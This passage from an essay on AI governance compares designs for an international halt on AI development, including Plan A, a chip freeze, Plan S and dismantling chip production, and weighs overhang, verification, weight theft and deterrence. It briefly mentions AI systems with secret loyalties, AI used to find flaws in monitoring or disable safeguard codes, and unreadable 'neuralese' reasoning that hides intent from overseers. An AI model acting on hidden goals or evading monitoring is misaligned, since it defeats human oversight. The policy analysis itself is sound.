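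Some readers replied that Critch was too hopeful about outsiders. One asked what good it does to call this the UN's job if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Another said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa, and Critch agreed. On that view, a government with allies could manage with weaker and safer AI than a lone company would need.

His objection also applies, perhaps more strongly, to a state that plans to impose a halt. If China believed that the United States was building an AI to shut down Chinese laboratories, it would have reason to hide chips, protect its data centres and perhaps attack first. The halt would then begin with more covert programmes and a better prepared opponent. A rival would have much less to fear from inspection tools that both sides can use. However, a leader could hardly enforce a halt on an unwilling rival without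 planning to, so it can reduce this problem only by making the rival more willing to accept one.

### An enforcer nobody can remove

An AI strong enough to enforce a halt for a century could also keep a bad government in power for as long. Bostrom calls this a major risk of any singleton. When a state turns bad today, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and better-run societies offer its citizens an example. None of this could happen under a singleton, because there would be no other states.

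A bad government might build the enforcer, or a faction might capture the enforcer later. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI systems with secret loyalties (hidden goals that favour a particular person or group) as one route to a totalitarian regime, and recommends audits to find them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* advises a national project to prepare a detailed response to power grabs from within. Such precautions seem most useful before the AI controls weapons, while people can still refuse to give it that control.

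An AI enforcer could allow some kinds of change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a system could prevent revolutions and still let people change its rules by voting. Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to have a time limit and a requirement to consider that it might have misinterpreted its goals, though he admitted that it might misinterpret that requirement too. Letting voters switch the enforcer off would make the halt depend again on each new generation wanting to keep it, but without that option the enforcer might go on blocking safe AI long after researchers had learned to build it.

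## Which designs last longer, and what happens when a halt breaks?

Until somebody trusts an AI system to enforce a halt, people have to maintain the halt themselves, and they may well fail. The rules they choose, especially what those rules freeze and what they let grow, affect how long the halt lasts and how dangerous the world is when it ends.

| Design | Methods | Chips in legal use | Permitted capability |
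|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Held back | Grow very fast, under monitoring | Rises in steps |
| Chip freeze | Improve slowly | Stay at today's number | Rises slowly |
| Plan S | Almost stop | May still grow | Stays put |
| Plan S with chip production dismantled | Almost stop | Shrink | Stays put |

### Plan A: few new methods, many new chips

Under Plan A, a consortium led by the United States and China would hold back new methods but let companies build enormous monitored data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would raise the limit on AI capability together and at the same rate.

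This should ease commercial pressure, since companies would keep selling better AI. Covert programmes would also fall behind. Half a million hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.25% of the 200 million in the world when the deal began, but only 0.0025% of the legal stock once it had grown a hundredfold.

But the governments would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling or ruled on a new method. A critic of the AI Futures Project complained that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch each other's compute and threaten to destroy it, but hardly explains how they would make decisions. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which makes it far more capable but also breaks many alignment techniques. The Chinese regulator approves the method, which alarms the American government. Kokotajlo expects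 the two governments to argue and threaten tariffs, and to use force only if one of them is truly frightened. His greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. If the ceiling never moved, governments would have far fewer of these arguments.

### Should researchers publish everything?

Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public. In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies could train new models only in special data centres, and anyone could look up the code and experiment records. The weights would stay secret. To stop people from smuggling them out, engineers would limit all outgoing traffic to about one megabyte per second and post a copy of it online.

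That limit protects the weights less than it seems to. A thief using the whole connection could steal a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about twelve days, and using 1% of it would take a little over three years. Scott Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but he may be assuming much larger models, which companies could well have by the 2030s.

The main argument that openness would prolong the halt is that it would keep companies from gaining an advantage through secret discoveries. For example, today's models mostly reason in readable text, called a chain of thought, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. A company might get better results from "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Each company now has a reason to work on neuralese in case its rivals do. If all research were public, each could see that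 its rivals weren't working on it, and a company that went first would soon have to share what it found.

Openness would also make cheating in monitored data centres harder. Rival companies, academics and foreign governments could search the records, and a cheat couldn't predict what they would look for. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that outside scientists wouldn't have to know in advance which information to request. Plan A calls for openness mainly to improve regulation. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban on a training method.

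The drawback of total transparency is that covert programmes can read the research too. The paper compares it with two more secretive systems. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside guarded sites but can go home, and auditors publish edited reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors live on site and can't send anything out. The table gives the paper's rough guesses at the share of algorithmic progress that would leak. The last two columns show how much a covert programme would gain from leaks alone in ten years, assuming it receives that share of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

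| System | Share leaked | Gain if legal methods improve threefold a year | Gain at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 1,600-fold | 40-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 175-fold | 13-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 5-fold | 2-fold |

Plan A protects against leaks mainly by producing few new methods that could leak. Total transparency is therefore much easier to defend under Plan A than under a halt that restricts chips but lets methods improve.

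Openness might also discourage discovery less than Plan A's authors hope. One participant in the discussion of the plan argued that a company could still profit from being first, and that someone could use a published technique to make an existing open model dangerous. Another imagined a company publishing a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce its results. The authors also worry that companies would avoid safety tests that might embarrass them in public.

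Governments could relax secrecy later, but they couldn't make published methods secret again. That is a good reason to begin with filtered transparency, at least until inspectors have found most of the hidden chips. A leader that imposed a halt on its rivals would be unlikely to choose openness anyway, because that would give away its lead.

### The dry tinder objection

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A could make a breakdown much more dangerous because compute builds up while the deal holds. That compute could then fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. He compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings.

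Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year until 2034 and more slowly after that. It reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

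Unused methods would pile up too. Companies could study new algorithms if they published them, but the consortium would forbid using those it thought too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to set off an explosion of their own.

All this could both shorten the halt and make its end more dangerous. A government that thought its rival could reach superintelligence within a week of cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

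Kokotajlo accepts the basic point and thinks a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. But Davidson's figures for 2040 are probably too extreme. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's results, take just as long however many chips a company has. If a tenth of the original year consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040, so governments would have weeks to respond instead of hours.

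The fivefold estimate is also uncertain. The same authors think that ten times as much compute for experiments makes ordinary research only 2.5 times as fast. Their figure for an explosion is presumably higher because the extra chips would also run more AI researchers. The table shows how much the results depend on this number, and its last column applies it to a covert programme with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute.

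| Speedup from ten times the compute | One-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times | Covert programme is slower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 days | 14 hours | 11-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 58 days | 9 days | 4-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 162 days | 72 days | 2-fold |

If chips greatly affect the speed of research, a huge legal stock of chips is very dangerous, but a small covert programme will be slow. If chips make little difference, the legal stock is less worrying and the covert programme more so. Assuming the worst about both is therefore inconsistent. Kokotajlo similarly argues that anyone who thinks a small covert programme could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest companies to get there in a few months, and should be even more alarmed by the current race.

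A faster explosion might not be much more dangerous if researchers were better prepared. One reviewer of Plan A expects the risk to depend mainly on how much people know about alignment when the explosion begins, and they would know more after several years of a halt. The people and AI systems in charge might also choose to go slower than their chips allowed.

Davidson grants that the objection matters little to someone already very pessimistic. If an explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much to the risk. The objection matters more if a chip shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether and the risk of extinction was only 10%.

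The deal has a roughly 48% chance of failing. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds. If the risk without a deal is 60%, the deal is worthwhile even if every breakdown ends in catastrophe, because the total risk is then about 51%. If the risk without a deal is only 10%, the deal makes things worse once the risk after a breakdown exceeds about 15%.

### Would governments destroy the chips?

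Plan A tries to solve this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Putting the data centres in Mongolia and Canada is a second safeguard in case somebody finds a way around the codes. Each country would keep a reserve of chips about as large as its stock before the deal, so a breakdown would return both to roughly where they started.

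Kokotajlo wants destruction to be expensive enough that no government would order it over a tariff dispute, but not so expensive that a government would let a rival build superintelligence instead. He also wants it to be possible without missile strikes near cities, which could start a world war.

Davidson doubts that governments could act quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, and a government needed three days to notice it and four to decide what to do, the government would not act until the explosion was half over. By then the country that broke the deal could have copied its weights and methods to another site, and might have sent troops to defend the data centres. It could also have used millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, or secretly disabled the codes. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work and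 keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres.

Kokotajlo proposes to solve the detection problem by putting the records online as the work happens, so that rivals and the public would notice a dangerous experiment about as soon as anyone could. That seems right for experiments that a company openly defends as safe, but a country cheating on purpose would try to falsify the records.

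The scheme also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would choose to destroy the chips. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A it would deter a government from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. It could avoid that loss by joining the race instead.

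China might also be in a worse position afterwards. In 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost everything but their reserves, the United States would have 80% and China 8%. If nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race with far more compute relative to the United States than it has today, and with the same methods. Davidson fears China might then win and put the whole world under a dictator, though he thinks Plan A reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases this risk.

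Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. Its rival would have to destroy the factories and robots as well, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and he expects enormously greater resistance to destroying an economy.

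Kokotajlo concedes that governments might lose the resolve to maintain a halt. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, some real progress on alignment, and other countries that are only half convinced. He argues that if those countries let the United States go ahead, it would be because they thought the outcome would probably be fine, and they would know much more than they do now. This is a reasonable defence of a breakdown that everybody can see coming, but it is less convincing for a secret one that takes two weeks.

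One way to make the threat credible would be to let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. Davidson suggests this, provided the systems are highly reliable. They would have to be, because a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by mistake within ten years.

A leader that imposed a halt couldn't expect its rival to take part in any of this. The leader could sell chips that stopped working without its codes, but the rival would keep making chips that didn't need them. Sabotage requires no agreement, and some strategists think the threat of it already deters AI powers from trying to dominate each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and the sabotage they have in mind ranges from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. The leader would have to fear sabotage too, especially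 while it was building the AI it needed to impose the halt.

### Freezing chips instead

Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories, at least at first, and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If such a halt failed, anyone racing to develop AI would start with today's chips and have to build more. A modern chip factory takes about three years to build, so other countries would have more time to notice the race and try to stop it. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it.

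The chip freeze is easier to reverse than Plan A. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, although it would take a while. If they started with Plan A and then decided that mutual destruction wouldn't work, they would have to persuade everyone to scrap data centres worth trillions of dollars.

But nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Kokotajlo also thinks new methods are more likely to break alignment techniques than larger versions of existing models are. And with plenty of chips, developers could use safe but inefficient methods. If readable reasoning took ten times as much compute as neuralese, Plan A's early growth would make up the difference in about a year and a half. With a fixed number of chips, developers who chose readable reasoning would get only a tenth as much useful work done. Davidson accepts that this is a serious drawback, but replies that researchers will have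 to learn to align neuralese eventually.

A reader at Forethought objected that progress in software is less predictable than progress in hardware. Somebody might discover a method that needs much less data, and the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on which research was safe. Covert programmes would also benefit from any method that leaked. Davidson would favour methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except the legal projects'. The first idea is fairly promising, because most past gains depended on scale.

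An older calculation gives some support to Habryka's guess that tight limits on compute would gain 15 to 30 years. In his 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, *Pause For Thought*, Alexander used an online tool that predicted runaway technological progress by 2040. The most drastic limits on compute he could enter moved the date to 2070. Companies have since bought many chips and come much closer to automating AI research, so the same limits would probably gain less time now.

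### Do halted technologies catch up?

Plan S would stop all large-scale research. Inspectors would still have to count chips and visit data centres, but they wouldn't need to read code or judge which methods were safe. There would also be little new research to leak. But there would be more commercial pressure and less help from AI with alignment.

Plan S doesn't necessarily stop chip production, since people would still want to run existing models. Better hardware could then pile up unused, and progress would come in one jump when the pause ended. Alexander described this form of the overhang argument in 2023.

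In 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI, searched for such jumps in several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. He looked for cases where an outside event had interrupted steady progress, which then caught up with its old trend.

The closest example was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but those pauses happened because engineers were stuck on technical problems, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens after a ban.

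The AI Impacts researcher concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or slower. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and talented students go elsewhere while it lasts. He noted that even advocates of nuclear power don't expect looser rules to make reactors a million times cheaper, which is what would happen if costs had secretly kept following their 1960s trend.

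Readers suggested warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited construction between the wars, and the American navy then grew several times over between 1940 and 1945. The researcher found the tonnage figures unreliable and thought that naval construction mostly followed the international situation. But a halt on AI might also end with two powers preparing for war and spending whatever they could.

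Chip companies would also invest less during a long pause. If Nvidia and its suppliers expected no large training runs for ten years, they would have less reason to design faster chips or build factories. Sceptics reply that people would go on buying chips to run existing models, and that Nvidia first made its chips for video games. Demand could still fall a lot. Anthropic, for example, spent only about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

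The history is therefore mildly reassuring about Plan S, especially if the halt lasts long enough for chip companies to cancel their plans. A six-month pause would hardly affect factories already under construction. The history is not reassuring about Plan A, because its governments would deliberately build up the supply of chips.

### Dismantling chip production

In the discussion of Plan A, one participant asked why governments frightened enough to sign the deal shouldn't get rid of the chip industry. They could destroy most AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They could also scatter the engineers who know how to build those machines. If the halt then broke down, nobody could resume the race at its old speed.

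Rebuilding would take a long time. ASML delivered its first prototypes of the most advanced machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use them for mass production until about 2018. A second attempt would be faster, since some of the plans and people would still be around. But governments couldn't ban only the newest machines, because TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, with the previous generation. Banning that generation as well would affect phones, cars and ordinary computers, so many more people would oppose the halt.

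Destroying legal chips would also make hidden ones more valuable than under an ordinary shutdown. If governments destroyed 90% of the roughly 200 million legal H100-equivalents, a programme with 500,000 hidden ones would have 2.4% of the world's stock instead of 0.25%. If they destroyed 99%, it would have 20%. The programme would work no faster, but everyone else would have much less AI to help them find it or defend themselves. One of Plan A's authors raised this objection, but said that dismantling the industry might turn out as well as Plan A or better.

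Governments could protect themselves by keeping a reserve of chips under joint guard. Even after destroying 99% of the legal stock, they would have two million H100-equivalents, four times as many as the covert programme. The covert programme would also shrink as its chips wore out, since no factory could replace them. The governments would have to make sure that neither side could seize the reserve if the deal failed.

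Dismantling chip factories makes much less sense for a leader acting alone. If the United States and its allies destroyed theirs and China kept its own, they would lose their main means of pressure and China would become the world's main supplier of AI chips. The leader would have to make China dismantle its industry at the same time, and would need some other way to enforce the halt afterwards.

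### Lasting longer or failing more safely

Some features make a halt last longer without making its failure any worse. One is starting before AI can do most AI research, because the racers then also have further to go if the halt breaks. Finding most of the world's chips early and holding back new methods also make a halt last longer and its failure less harmful.

Wealth creates the most serious conflict between making a halt last and limiting the danger if it breaks. The data centres that fund Plan A's dividends would also speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal failed. A chip freeze or a full shutdown would be safer in that respect, but fewer people would have a stake in keeping it.

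Deterrence has a similar problem. As long as the new data centres are a small part of the economy, a threat to destroy them is believable, but losing them wouldn't hurt a cheat much. Once losing them would ruin both sides, neither may be willing to carry out the threat. Getting rid of chips avoids this dilemma but makes hidden ones more valuable, so governments would need to be much surer that they had found every chip.

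A chip freeze with a guarded reserve and restricted publication looks like the best starting point for a joint halt. Plan A would be better if alignment needed huge amounts of compute, or if the public wouldn't accept a halt without rapid economic growth.

Governments could also combine the two designs, because Plan A's overhang is small at first. The authors estimate that after one year of fivefold growth in compute, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would still take about four months. After two years of growth it would take a little over five weeks, and after three about two weeks. If a deal is most likely to collapse in its first years, many breakdowns would come while the overhang was still fairly small. Governments could let compute grow for a year or two, use it for alignment research, and then stop adding chips until they had tested whether they could detect a violation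 and shut down a data centre within days.
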